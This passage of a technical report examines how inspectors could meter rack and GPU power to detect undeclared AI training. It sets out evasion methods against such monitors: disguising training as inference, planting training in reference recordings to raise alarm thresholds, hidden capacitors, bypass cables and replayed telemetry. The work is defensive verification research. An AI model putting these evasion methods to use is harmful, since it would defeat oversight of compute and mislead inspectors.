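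NVIDIA's result is therefore good evidence that rack capacitors can hide brief pulses, but not power swings that repeat once a second. At a site with GB300 racks, a fast meter on the incoming supply would probably still record the cadence of many training runs.

### The larger store in Vera Rubin racks

NVIDIA's next-generation rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 GPUs but stores 400 joules per GPU, about six times as much as its predecessor. Mughees and colleagues put the rack's power at 190–230 kilowatts. At 230 kilowatts, a 30% drop is a swing of 69 kilowatts. The rack's 28.8 kilojoules of storage could flatten that swing for cycles of up to 1.7 seconds, or cadences above 0.6 cycles a second. This covers most of the 0.5–1.5 cycles a second that Kimpson and colleagues assumed for training, so an inspector can't rely on the incoming supply to show the cadence on these racks.

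Equipment specifications support the figure of 400 joules per GPU. *800 VDC Architecture* (Huntington and Tu, 2026), an NVIDIA white paper, lists 1,200 joules of storage for each 18.3-kilowatt power supply. Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a manufacturer's data sheet, describes a 110-kilowatt shelf with six such supplies. NVIDIA's design has four feeds, any three of which can carry the rack's full load. If each feed has one shelf, the rack's 24 supplies can store a total of 28,800 joules, or 400 for each of its 72 GPUs.

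Each supply contains its own capacitors, so spare supplies add storage. A fully loaded supply whose power dropped by 30% once a second would need 1,370 joules to flatten the swing, slightly more than it has. But if 24 supplies share 230 kilowatts, each carries only 9.6 kilowatts and needs 720 joules. An operator could therefore strengthen the smoothing by installing more supplies than the rack needs.

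### What can still flatten the direct-current side

A meter between the power shelves and the servers avoids smoothing by the capacitors in the shelves, but not smoothing by the GPUs themselves. The GB300 rack, for instance, has what NVIDIA calls a power burner, which makes a GPU consume power without doing useful work when its average power falls towards idle. The burner stops at once if the job resumes, and otherwise lowers the power gradually. It can therefore keep power up during a pause too long for the capacitors to cover. Operators can adjust the burner through ordinary management software.

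Vera Rubin may further reduce the difference between the two sides. Its GPUs continuously monitor how full the capacitors are, which NVIDIA says helps flatten the power profile more efficiently. If the GPUs respond by changing their own power, some of the smoothing will also appear on the direct-current side. A meter there would then record a weaker cadence than it would for the same job on an older rack.

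Servers can also contain energy storage. Mohammadi and colleagues describe small banks of supercapacitors close to the GPUs as a way to absorb short power spikes. Such a bank would be downstream of a meter on the rack's direct-current side, so the inspector needs to know what is inside the servers before treating that meter's readings as unsmoothed.

### Whether backup batteries can smooth the load

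Some versions of NVIDIA's equipment also have batteries beside the rack, in a separate power rack that supplies neighbouring compute racks. A set of four backup battery units there can deliver 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds, or 4.8 megajoules, which is 4,000 times what the capacitors in one power supply hold. If the set could charge as fast as it discharges, it could flatten a 69-kilowatt swing with a period of up to four and a half minutes. That would be enough to smooth out the cadence and many checkpoint pauses as well.

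Backup units normally charge too slowly to flatten a rack's power swings. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, published reference designs deliver power for minutes but take hours to recharge. A battery that takes an hour to replace 4.8 megajoules charges at only 1.3 kilowatts. To flatten a 69-kilowatt swing with high and low phases of equal length, it would have to absorb 34.5 kilowatts in every low phase. It could help with the peaks for a short time, but would then be nearly empty if an outage came.

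Backup units can vary their charging power in normal operation, which gives an operator some control over the rack's incoming power. Mohammadi and colleagues consider the units suited to slow adjustments but warn that frequent, fast cycling would age the batteries.

A rack's backup batteries can smooth its load only if their converters can charge them fast enough and the controls let them cycle outside an outage.

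### EasyRider: a rack battery built for smoothing

The Stanford researchers behind *EasyRider* built a rack battery specifically to cycle in normal use. It sits between the rack and the line that supplies the row. A sensor measures the rack's current, and the battery opposes every change in it according to

$$\frac{di_B}{dt}+\beta\,i_B+\frac{di_R}{dt}=0.$$

Here $i_R$ is the rack's current, $i_B$ is the battery's current (positive when charging), and $\beta$ is the fastest change in upstream power allowed each second, as a fraction of the rack's rated power. The prototype uses 0.1, or 10% per second. When the rack's power suddenly falls, the battery at first absorbs the whole difference. Its share then falls to 37% after 10 seconds and 5% after 30. Upstream power therefore takes about 30 seconds to reach its new level, even when the rack's power changes within milliseconds.

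The prototype can supply 10 kilowatts at 400 volts DC. The team tested it on a published power trace from a large training cluster and on traces from a small language model that they trained on two old GPUs. In the tests, the upstream power never changed by more than the permitted 10% a second. The team also projected the result to a 40-megawatt cluster with a battery at every rack, but nobody has built that system.

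In *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) control the battery with an analogue circuit, which avoids the delay of software. The battery's converter can reach a new charging rate almost immediately, and a filter of coils and capacitors removes fluctuations faster than about 4 cycles a second. An inspector therefore can't count on finding the sharp spikes that a slower battery would leave upstream.

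The design does not remove the cadence completely. From the equation above, the share of a fluctuation at frequency $f$ that remains upstream is

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\beta^2+(2\pi f)^2}}.$$

| Period of the fluctuation | Share left upstream |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.6% |
| 2 seconds | 3.2% |
| 22 seconds | 33% |
| 60 seconds | 69% |

The 22-second row matches the deepest dips in the cluster trace the team used. A meter on the incoming side would still record that rhythm at a third of its strength, but a detector with 16-second frames would need longer ones to resolve it.

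The meter's noise determines whether the remaining 1.6% of a one-second cadence is detectable. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the fluctuations surrounding the cadence had about 1,000 times the spectral power of the noise. EasyRider would reduce the spectral power at one cycle a second by a factor of about 4,000, leaving those fluctuations at a quarter of the noise. The simulated noise was 0.5% of the average reading. Lowering it to 0.05% would reduce its spectral power by a factor of 100, so the fluctuations would have 25 times the spectral power of the noise. A more precise meter could therefore detect the fluctuations that EasyRider leaves, if the battery's electronics do not add others of similar size.

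An operator who wanted to hide more could choose a smaller $\beta$, at the cost of a larger battery. The smallest capacity that works is

$$E_B=\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma\,\beta}\,P_{\text{rated}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest drop in the rack's power as a share of its rating and $\gamma$ is the share of the battery's capacity that the operator is willing to use. With drops of 80%, a battery that stays between 40% and 60% full, and a limit of 10% a second, this comes to 40 seconds of the rack's full power. A limit of 1% a second would need 400 seconds. It would also leave only 0.16% of a one-second cadence upstream.

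The 40 seconds is less than the 60 seconds of energy in NVIDIA's backup units, so a backup system with enough units to carry the whole rack would hold enough energy for this kind of smoothing. But it may lack a converter that can charge quickly and cells that can withstand the wear.

*EasyRider* is more optimistic about battery wear than Mohammadi and colleagues. An ageing model predicted that the battery would last about 60 years on one measured training trace and about a decade on a trace with deeper, more frequent swings. But the prototype's battery is very large for its load. It holds about 7.4 kilowatt-hours, enough to run the 10-kilowatt load for 44 minutes, and smoothing uses less than 1% of that capacity. A backup unit with one minute of energy would use 44 times as large a share of its capacity to do the same smoothing. The long lifetimes therefore don't apply to an ordinary backup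 unit that an operator has reprogrammed.

Cost is unlikely to stop an operator from metering at the rack. The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price per watt, the system would add less than 1.25% to the estimated $3.7 million cost of a GB200 rack.

### Where unsmoothed power flows in each layout

NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* proposes capacitors near the racks to handle fast power fluctuations and large batteries at the utility connection to handle slower ones. The best place for a meter depends on where the building converts alternating current to direct current, because the capacitors often sit in the same equipment. Huntington and Tu describe four arrangements for this conversion. NVIDIA expects them to coexist, with alternating current remaining the default for now.

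| Layout | Stores near the racks | Where the power is still unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating current to the rack | Capacitors in the rack's power shelves | 54-volt busbar inside the rack |
| Power rack | Capacitors and optional backup batteries in the power rack | 800-volt cables to the compute rack |
| Row-level power centre | Capacitors in the power centre, or in or near the racks | 800-volt line along the row, or only inside the racks |
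| Hall-level conversion | Capacitors in or near the racks; the direct-current system can also include batteries | Probably only inside the racks |

In the standard layout, 480-volt alternating current runs all the way to the compute rack. The rack's shelves convert it to 54 volts and feed a busbar, a thick metal conductor that distributes power to the servers. The capacitors are inside the shelves, so an inspector has to measure inside the rack to take a reading downstream of them.

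The power rack is the most convenient layout for an inspector. It takes in alternating current and sends 800-volt direct current to one or two neighbouring compute racks. Its capacitors and backup batteries are in its own cabinet. The cables to the compute racks come after both, so a meter on them would record the servers' full power swing without anyone opening a server cabinet. A second shelf inside the compute rack lowers the 800 volts to 54, so the inspector would have to check that it contains no large energy store of its own. Huntington and Tu expected production of the power rack to begin in the third quarter of 2026.

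A row-level power centre serves a whole row from one end and can deliver up to 2 megawatts. NVIDIA expects it no earlier than the third quarter of 2027. One version uses the same kind of power shelves as the power rack. If those shelves keep their capacitors, the 800-volt line along the row carries unsmoothed power, and the inspector could measure each rack's share where its cable branches off. Another version uses large rectifiers derived from uninterruptible power supplies. Its capacitors could be in or near the compute racks, in which case the line along the row would carry smoothed power. Two power centres with the same voltage and rating could therefore need meters in different places.

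Hall-level conversion moves the equipment further from the racks, into blocks of about 4.8 megawatts that could stand outdoors. Huntington and Tu would place capacitors in or near the compute racks to stabilize each rack's demand at its connection to the building. If this works, a meter at that connection would record the smoothed load, and the inspector would again have to measure inside the rack.

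Future racks may also lack the 54-volt busbar. In NVIDIA's planned Kyber rack, 800-volt power goes directly to each compute node, where a converter beside the GPU lowers it to 12 volts. An inspector would then need to measure the 800-volt supply inside the rack, on the servers' side of any capacitors. Because designers can choose where to put the capacitors, an inspection agreement would do better to define the metering point by its position relative to energy storage than by a name such as "rack input".

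### Measuring thousands of amperes

The direct-current side gives the clearest signal, but in today's racks it carries very large currents. At 54 volts, a 230-kilowatt rack draws about 4,300 amperes. NVIDIA rates the liquid-cooled busbars in its present rack design for up to 5,000 amperes.

A single sensor on the busbar might also miss part of the load. If several shelves feed the busbar and many servers draw from it along its length, the full current might not pass through any one point. The inspector could measure the shelves' outputs instead. The shelf in Flex's data sheet has three output connectors, which together carry about 2,100 amperes at full power. A rack with four such shelves would need twelve sensors, each able to measure about 700 amperes.

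The incoming side carries smaller currents but also has several conductors. Each of Flex's shelves has two power cords, so four shelves would have eight. With three-phase power and no neutral wire, two current sensors per cord are enough if the inspector also measures the voltages, so the eight cords would need sixteen sensors.

Fewer sensors might be enough if the inspector needs only the cadence. Flex's shelves actively share current among themselves, so each shelf's output should rise and fall with the whole rack's power draw. But the operator controls the shelves and could change how they divide the load. To measure total energy, the inspector has to meter every feed, including spare ones that normally carry little power.

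The task is much easier at 800 volts, because the same rack draws about 290 amperes. The power rack's cables carry up to 125 amperes each, so three would be enough for the load, not counting spares.

### Clamps, shunts and Hall-effect sensors

Engineers have three common ways to measure such currents.

| Sensor | Alternating current | Direct current | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-transformer clamp | Yes | No | Closes around an insulated cable |
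| Hall-effect clamp | Yes | Yes | Closes around a cable or busbar |
| Shunt | Yes | Yes | Becomes part of the circuit |

A current transformer is a coil around a magnetic core. The changing magnetic field of an alternating current induces a smaller current in the coil. This works well on the incoming cords of a conventional rack because the transformer reproduces the slow variation that the training cadence causes in the strength of the 50- or 60-hertz current. A steady direct current induces nothing, so current transformers are unsuitable for the 54-volt busbar or the 800-volt cables.

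A Hall-effect sensor responds to the magnetic field itself, so it can measure direct current. A clamp with such a sensor can go around an 800-volt cable without cutting it, which matters because the power rack's cables switch off if their connection breaks. The clamp must enclose only one conductor. If it encloses both the outgoing and return conductors, their magnetic fields cancel and the reading is close to zero.

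Hall-effect readings can drift with temperature, and nearby conductors can disturb them, particularly in a crowded rack. A 1% error at 230 kilowatts is 2.3 kilowatts, or about 70% of one GPU's share of the rack's power. If the error is steady, it accumulates in an energy total. It affects the cadence much less, because a constant offset disappears when the inspector looks only at changes in power, and a 69-kilowatt swing is thirty times the error.

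A shunt is a precise resistor in the path of the current. The inspector measures the small voltage across it and divides by its resistance to get the current. Shunts are accurate and fast, but someone has to shut down the circuit to install one, and they turn some of the power into heat. A shunt of 10 millionths of an ohm in a 4,300-ampere busbar would produce a signal of 43 millivolts and about 185 watts of heat. In a 125-ampere cable, a shunt with a similar signal would produce about 6 watts.

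An inspector adding sensors to existing equipment can use current-transformer clamps on the alternating-current cords and Hall-effect clamps on the 800-volt cables. The 54-volt busbar is harder to meter because a clamp has to fit around a large conductor in a confined space. A shunt is more practical if the manufacturer builds it in.

### Meters already in the equipment

Much of this equipment already measures power. Flex's shelf reports its condition through Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers over a network. Huntington and Tu include power metering in the distribution system of the row-level power centre. Their proposed designs also put monitors where each rack's cable branches off, to detect leaks by comparing the outgoing and return currents. These monitors would not replace power meters, because the difference between the currents in a healthy cable is close to zero however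 much power it carries.

Built-in readings may be too slow for an inspector. According to *EasyRider*, rack telemetry can take up to a second to register a sudden change in power. A delay alone is harmless, since the inspector can analyse the readings afterwards, but averaging over a second would remove most of the cadence. The inspector also needs to know which side of the capacitors each sensor is on, because a shelf could report its input, its output or both.

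The operator also controls these readings. In Flex's design, operators can update the firmware of the shelf's controller while the system runs.

The equipment that smooths a rack's power draw may contain the most useful sensor. To cancel a change in the rack's current, Jensen and colleagues' battery must measure that current on the unsmoothed side, and fast enough to react. As with a site battery, an inspector could place a separate sensor on the same conductor, or combine readings from the battery and the incoming supply. If the smoothing is done by capacitors inside a sealed power supply, the inspector can't reach the unsmoothed side and would have to measure the power supply's output.

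## Meters at the accelerator

An inspector can get power readings for a single accelerator from a current probe or from on-chip telemetry. The inspector owns the probe and clamps it around the cable feeding the GPU. It measures only current, but can do so millions of times a second. On NVIDIA GPUs, the telemetry comes through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a software interface to the chip's sensors. NVML reports temperature, memory use and clock speed as well as power, but its values update only tens of times a second.

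In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that a privileged host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs.

### What still filters the signal

A probe on the cable feeding a GPU is downstream of the site battery, the uninterruptible supply, the rack's capacitors and any backup batteries, so none of them smooths the current it measures. Only capacitors on the GPU's own board and features that change the chip's consumption, such as NVIDIA's power burner, can smooth the signal before it reaches the probe.

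The board's capacitors are too small to hide a training step. Suppose they total 5 millifarads at 12 volts, and the voltage can sag by half a volt. They can then release about 0.03 joules, enough to offset a 300-watt change for a tenth of a millisecond. Flattening a 300-watt swing that repeats once a second would take 75 joules, or 2,500 times as much.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that at most about 1.5% of the signal's power was above 20 kHz in any phase of training or inference. The main exception was an idle GPU, which produced high-frequency noise and a 500 kHz tone, probably from the board's voltage regulators.

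Their GPU was an H200 NVL, a plug-in card with its own supply cable. In a rack such as the GB300 NVL72, GPUs share boards with other processors, so the inspector may have no separate cable for each GPU to clamp a meter around.

### How a fast probe follows a slow cycle

The probe in these experiments is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire around the cable. A changing current $i$ induces a voltage in the loop,

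$$v(t) = M\,\frac{di}{dt},$$

where $M$ depends on the coil. Electronics then add up this voltage over time to recover the shape of the current. Like a current transformer, the coil does not respond to a steady current, and this particular probe also loses most fluctuations slower than 34 cycles a second.

The probe cannot directly measure the slow change in current from a training step that repeats once a second. But the current also fluctuates rapidly within each step, and these fluctuations grow and shrink as the chip moves from one kind of work to another. The experimenters calculated the average strength of the fluctuations in each 2-millisecond frame. This average, called the envelope, follows the once-a-second cycle.

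### Recognising training on one GPU

A training step has three phases. The forward pass runs data through the model, the backward pass calculates how each parameter should change, and the optimizer update makes the changes. Inference has only the forward pass. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so it uses less power than the other phases and appears as a brief dip. This dip is a different clue from the facility-level cadence.

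For each of 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, Gargiulo and Kulp made ten five-second recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. They also made ten recordings of each of 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU, for a total of 930 recordings.

Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses 30 features of each recording, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band, none of which depends on the signal's absolute strength. One forest separates AI from other work, and another separates training from inference. The classifier was 97% accurate on models left out of its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

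The probe took 10 million readings a second, but cutting this to 38,000 lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 96.6% to 94.6%. The phases differed most clearly at frequencies below 200 Hz, so even slower sampling might work, though the team did not test it.

The team then altered the training programs in four ways to make them resemble inference, producing another 680 recordings. These disguises slowed training by 28–69% on the four models for which the team reported this figure. A classifier trained on three disguises and tested on the fourth caught at least 99% of the recordings in three of the four cases.

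The classifier did much worse on the remaining disguise, which mixes small updates to a limited part of the model into a long stream of inference. It caught 48–88% of these recordings, a 95% interval that reflects differences between models. The update filled only about 1% of each five-second recording, so it barely changed features calculated over the whole recording.

The team therefore added a rule that looks for the dip itself. It compares the quietest 20 milliseconds with the typical level:

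$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest 20 ms average of the envelope}}{\text{median of the envelope}}.$$

The disguised recordings typically had a depth of 0.68, well above the team's thresholds of 0.32–0.47. The rule also requires most of the signal in the dip to lie below 10 kHz, which excludes idle moments. With this rule, the classifier caught at least 98% of the disguised recordings. But the team designed the rule for this disguise, so 48–88% is a better guide to how the method would handle a new disguise.

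Another weakness is that all the inference recordings show models reading prompts, and none shows them generating text.

### A check against declared work

A signature check flags anything that doesn't resemble the declared work, so unlike this classifier, it needs no examples of training workloads. Kimpson tested it with the same type of GPU and probe, taking about 200,000 readings a second. The 23.4 hours of recordings cover 62 runs over several days, and every AI workload used the same small language model (168 million parameters).

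Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of the declared work, which was generating text, reading prompts and idling. This method repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. A recording unlike the others is separated from them after only a few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the five-second windows in separate recordings of declared work scored above it. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows, starting one second apart, scored above the threshold.

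On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among periods of text generation. The recording cut 4 of them short, and the check detected the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began, probably because it had not yet ended after the previous episode. For the remaining 141, the median detection delay was 3 seconds after the first training step.

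The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour. No false alarms occurred during text generation, but the test was so short that the true rate could still be about six an hour.

The episodes also tested only one way of hiding training, alternating it with inference. In other recordings, training and inference ran side by side on the GPU. The check flagged every window in those recordings, but sometimes narrowly, with a lowest score of 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629. Kimpson did not tune any disguise to evade the check and did not include the one that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. A perfect score on 188 episodes is therefore weak evidence that the check would catch an operator who studies it.

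An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The check's alarm was on for 99.8% of the time that the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs. The check also flagged a run that calculated training updates and then discarded them, so no model was trained.

Kimpson also applied Gargiulo and Kulp's method to the new recordings, using classifiers fitted to their original data. A classifier fitted only to ordinary work missed one of the three runs that did training and inference at the same time. A classifier also fitted to disguised training caught all three, but labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. Some of this may come from differences in equipment, since Kimpson's version of the method was only 91% accurate on the original recordings. Even so, high accuracy on one set of recordings did not guarantee sensible results on another set from the same type of GPU.

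### When the reference recordings are wrong

The signature check depends on two sets of recordings of declared work. One defines normal activity, and the other sets the alarm threshold. Kimpson changed each set in turn.

| Recordings defining normal work | Recordings setting the threshold | 188 hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompt reading, idle | Text generation, idle | All detected | One, during idle |
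| Text generation | Text generation | Alarm already on for 164 | Almost constant during idle |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | All missed | None |

Because neither set included idle time, the check treated it as undeclared work. The constant false alarms made the check useless, but they also revealed the mistake.

In the last row, the monitor failed, but it would have appeared to the inspector to work perfectly. Idle recordings were missing from the definition of normal work, so they got high scores. They were included in the set used to choose the threshold, so their scores raised it from 0.629 to 0.786. Hidden training then scored below the threshold and was not flagged.

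An operator could cause a similar failure by running training while the inspector makes the reference recordings. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed, so if training makes up about 5% of those windows, the threshold rises to the level of training. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 windows of training to 340 windows of declared work completely hid the hardest side-by-side run. Adding training to the recordings that define normal work also made the check fail. A 7% share hid one kind of training, but the hardest side-by-side run remained partly detectable until the share was much larger.

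The inspector can test the monitor by running known training and checking that the alarm goes off. This exposes the fault in the table, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. It does not expose every fault, because after the 18 training windows had raised the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run. The test therefore has to use training that resembles declared work as closely as a hidden run would.

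A reference can also go out of date. When Kimpson used a few minutes of text generation from one day as the reference, the check flagged 29% of text generation on other days. With recordings from several days as the reference, it flagged only 0.6% of text generation on the test day. Kimpson likens the problem to warhead verification, in which inspectors have to establish that a template is genuine before they compare a warhead with it.

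### The chip's own readings

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training with a classifier that used nine NVML readings taken once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic between the GPU and its host. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the classifier was 98.2% accurate with 30-second windows.

These readings are too slow to capture the cadence, so the classifier instead combines 166 features, such as how memory use changes at the start of a job and how power and memory vary together. It also transferred well to a GPU model that the team left out of the training data, with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary work.

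The team then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. In the final round, the team used its knowledge of how the previous classifier worked to design the disguises, and the most effective one reduced that classifier's detection rate to 6%. A new classifier caught every type of disguise it had been trained on, but when it was trained without examples of the hardest type, it caught only 43% of that type. As in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the hardest type combined small updates with a large amount of inference.

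The 43% and the probe's 48–88% can't be compared directly because the two teams used different models and recording lengths. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe's faster sampling makes such disguises harder, which is plausible because readings taken a second apart can miss a brief dip.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use limits how well an operator can disguise training as inference, because training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. However, the inspector does not know how much text the chip is processing, so an operator could explain the extra energy by claiming to serve three times as many requests.

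Their results also assume that the operator cannot alter the readings. If the operator could, it could replay telemetry from permitted work, and no improvement to the classifier would help.

### From one GPU to a cluster

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson | Rahman and Tajdari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Probe on the supply cable | Probe on the supply cable | On-chip telemetry |
| Hardware | One H200 | One H200 | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together |
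| Largest model trained | 21 billion parameters | 168 million | 70 billion |
| Recorded time | 2.2 hours | 23.4 hours | 117 GPU-hours |

Neither probe experiment involved communication between chips, so they provide little evidence of what the power draw of a large training run would look like. Waiting for other GPUs should add regular dips to each chip's power, which could make training easier to recognise. But a large model may also need several GPUs for inference, and these wait for one another too.

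The dip from the optimizer update, which Gargiulo and Kulp's detector relies on, may be much shorter in a large run. In the probe experiments, one GPU updated the entire model, but operators of large runs commonly divide the update among many chips. If 10,000 GPUs share the update of a trillion-parameter model, each handles 100 million parameters, about 1/200 as many as the GPU that updated the largest model Gargiulo and Kulp tested. The dip would shrink accordingly, although the exchange of results around it might leave a new pattern.

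Rahman and Tajdari's tests with up to eight GPUs are the best evidence on this question. Their classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran on several GPUs at once. They attribute this to the distinctive communication between the GPUs, though none of the nine readings directly measures traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Nobody has done a similar test with current probes, or with chips in many servers.

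False alarms also become a bigger problem as the number of chips grows. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idling. At the same rate, a site with 83,000 GPUs and a probe on each GPU would produce about 10,000 an hour. To keep the whole site to one false alarm a day, each probe could raise only one every 227 years.

The inspector could respond by acting only when many chips are in alarm at once. If honest GPUs are in alarm 0.1% of the time and their alarms are independent, a group of 1,000 will have one in alarm on average. The chance that ten or more are in alarm at any given moment is about one in ten million. A large training run would set off far more than ten alarms. But alarms on honest GPUs may not be independent, because a software update or a new model could change the current in thousands of them on the same day.

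The reference recordings would also have to cover everything the site does. Kimpson's declared work came from one model, but a commercial operator might serve dozens and change them often. The experiments do not show how the effort of recording or the number of false alarms would grow with that variety.

Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference useful, but too coarse to verify rules about which kinds of training an operator may do, so even a perfect classifier of the two would not be enough to verify those rules.

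### Activity without energy totals

A Rogowski probe cannot measure how much energy a GPU uses, because it reads zero for any steady draw, whether 300 watts or 600. If the probe's sensitivity falls in proportion to frequency below 34 Hz, it records only about 3% of the amplitude of a fluctuation that repeats once a second.

The experimental setup also did not measure voltage, which the inspector needs to convert current into power, or the current that the card draws through its slot on the server board. Under the PCIe standard, the slot can supply up to 75 watts, which is an eighth of the total for a 600-watt card.

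These probes therefore can't support what Scher and Thiergart call power accounting, in which the inspector compares a site's power with what its declared chips should use. They also can't supply the energy totals from which Kimpson and colleagues derived limits on hidden computation. Both methods need a voltage measurement and a sensor that measures steady current, such as a Hall-effect clamp or a shunt.

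A single sensor might be able to do both jobs, because almost all the useful signal lies below 20 kHz and some sensors that measure steady current are fast enough to cover that range. Such a sensor could also tighten the limit on hidden computation by showing when the card on site is idle. Kimpson and colleagues note that testing cards elsewhere does not remove the uncertainty about overhead power.

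NVML does report steady power. Rahman and Tajdari compared its readings with those of a plug-in meter on a desktop computer. In ordinary workloads, the computer drew 76 watts at the wall plus 0.97 watts for each watt NVML reported. Some of the disguises also made the CPU work hard, which raised consumption outside the GPU from about 70–80 watts to 180–230 watts. Neither NVML nor a probe on the GPU's cable would record this increase.

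### What a detailed recording can reveal

An operator may object that a recording detailed enough to identify training could also expose trade secrets. Researchers have repeatedly used side-channel attacks, which exploit a chip's physical behaviour, to recover information about a model.

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a GPU's power cable, where an inspector's probe would go. With 47,000 readings a second, they identified the type of operation in progress with about 97% accuracy. They reconstructed the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. The networks were much smaller than today's language models, but the sensor was slower than the probes in the 2026 experiments.

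Slower readings do not remove the risk. Rahman and Tajdari describe NVML telemetry as privacy-preserving because it contains no model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or training data. But in *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used only seven power and temperature readings a second to identify a model's family with average accuracy above 89%. They could also distinguish models by number of layers and attention heads. Their method chose among known designs, so it might not reconstruct an unfamiliar one. NVIDIA responded that users with sensitive workloads should disable telemetry, which would also remove the readings an inspector needs.

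The usual reply is that these attacks recover a model's architecture rather than its weights, which are far more valuable. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, writes in Computer Architecture Today that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a GPU, but under much easier conditions. They held a probe next to the exposed chip of a small computer running a two-layer network and took 20 billion readings a second, or about 22 per clock cycle. If a meter takes 38,000 readings a second from a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, each reading covers about 26 billion operations, so the effect of any single weight would be extremely hard to recover.

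This reply is strong for weights, but the recording could still be harmful. Kimpson and colleagues' measurements showed that the values in a calculation affect power, so some information about them may reach the cable. Horvath and colleagues also point out that when a company adapts a public model by changing a small set of weights, an attacker needs to recover only that set. An AI company may also regard its architecture, batch size or training schedule as secret.

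An inspector could reduce the risk by analysing the signal beside the GPU and keeping only the result. A probe like Kimpson's produces about 400 kilobytes of data a second, or 2.9 petabytes a day across 83,000 GPUs. Storing only the 25 features from each window would cut this by a factor of about 4,000. Keeping only an alarm signal would reveal even less. But nobody has tested how much the features reveal about a model, and the inspector would lose the raw recording needed to investigate an alarm.

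The operator could instead keep the recording sealed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes this for data entering and leaving a site. Network taps compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later demand the matching data, which goes to a facility designed to check it without exposing it. The same arrangement could work for power recordings, and the inspector would open only those around an alarm.

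Any such facility has to protect both sides' secrets, because Rahman and Tajdari's final round showed how much an operator gains from knowing the detector. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a possible tool called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor. In model testing, it can hide the model from the regulator and the tests from the operator. Existing versions have security flaws that could leak either side's information.

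The signature check has another problem, because reading the operator's code during the reference recordings would reveal far more than measuring the current in a cable.

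## How well each meter can be protected against tampering

The detection rates in the earlier sections hold only if nobody interferes with the meter. Kimpson and colleagues exclude tampering from their threat model, and the probe experiments used a GPU that nobody was trying to hide. A real inspector would have to leave equipment for months in a building that the operator runs.

The readings are trustworthy only if four conditions hold. The sensor must measure current and voltage correctly. The data link must deliver the readings unaltered, without substituting old ones. The wiring must carry all of the load's power through the sensor. The inspector must know about every energy store downstream of the meter.

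A sensor that reads 2% low at a 100 MW site hides 2 MW from the energy total, enough to power about 1,000 of the processors at Colossus 2, but it would barely affect the search for a cadence. A compromised data link is much worse, because the operator could send the inspector last week's readings from inference while the site trains a model.

### A perfect meter with a hidden store behind it

Suppose a rack at the Meta site is training a model, and its power alternates between 49 and 38.6 kilowatts once a second, with equal time at each level. The inspector has metered the rack's incoming supply. The sensor is accurate, its seal is intact, its data is authentic and no other cable feeds the rack. But the operator has installed undeclared capacitors inside the rack. They supply 5.2 kilowatts in each high phase and absorb as much in each low phase, so the meter correctly records a steady 43.8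 kilowatts. The inspector sees no cadence and concludes that the rack is not training.

The capacitors need to hold only 2.6 kilojoules. Three power supplies of the type specified for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks hold 3.6 kilojoules, so the hidden capacitors could fit inside equipment that a rack needs anyway. Better seals on the meter would not help, because the meter is working properly. If the operator had declared the capacitors, the inspector could have measured downstream of them.

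This deception barely changes the energy total. Apart from losses, 2.6 kilojoules can shift a thirty-day average by only about a thousandth of a watt. A hidden cable affects both the energy total and the measured cadence. If it carries 5 kilowatts around the meter for thirty days, the meter does not record 3,600 kilowatt-hours or any cadence in that power. Electricity thieves exploit the same weakness when they connect a load ahead of a meter, which then accurately records only part of what they use.

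### How easily people defeat seals

A seal is meant to leave evidence that someone opened whatever it closes, but it does not keep anyone out. Defeating a seal means opening it and resealing with the original seal or a copy, without the inspector noticing.

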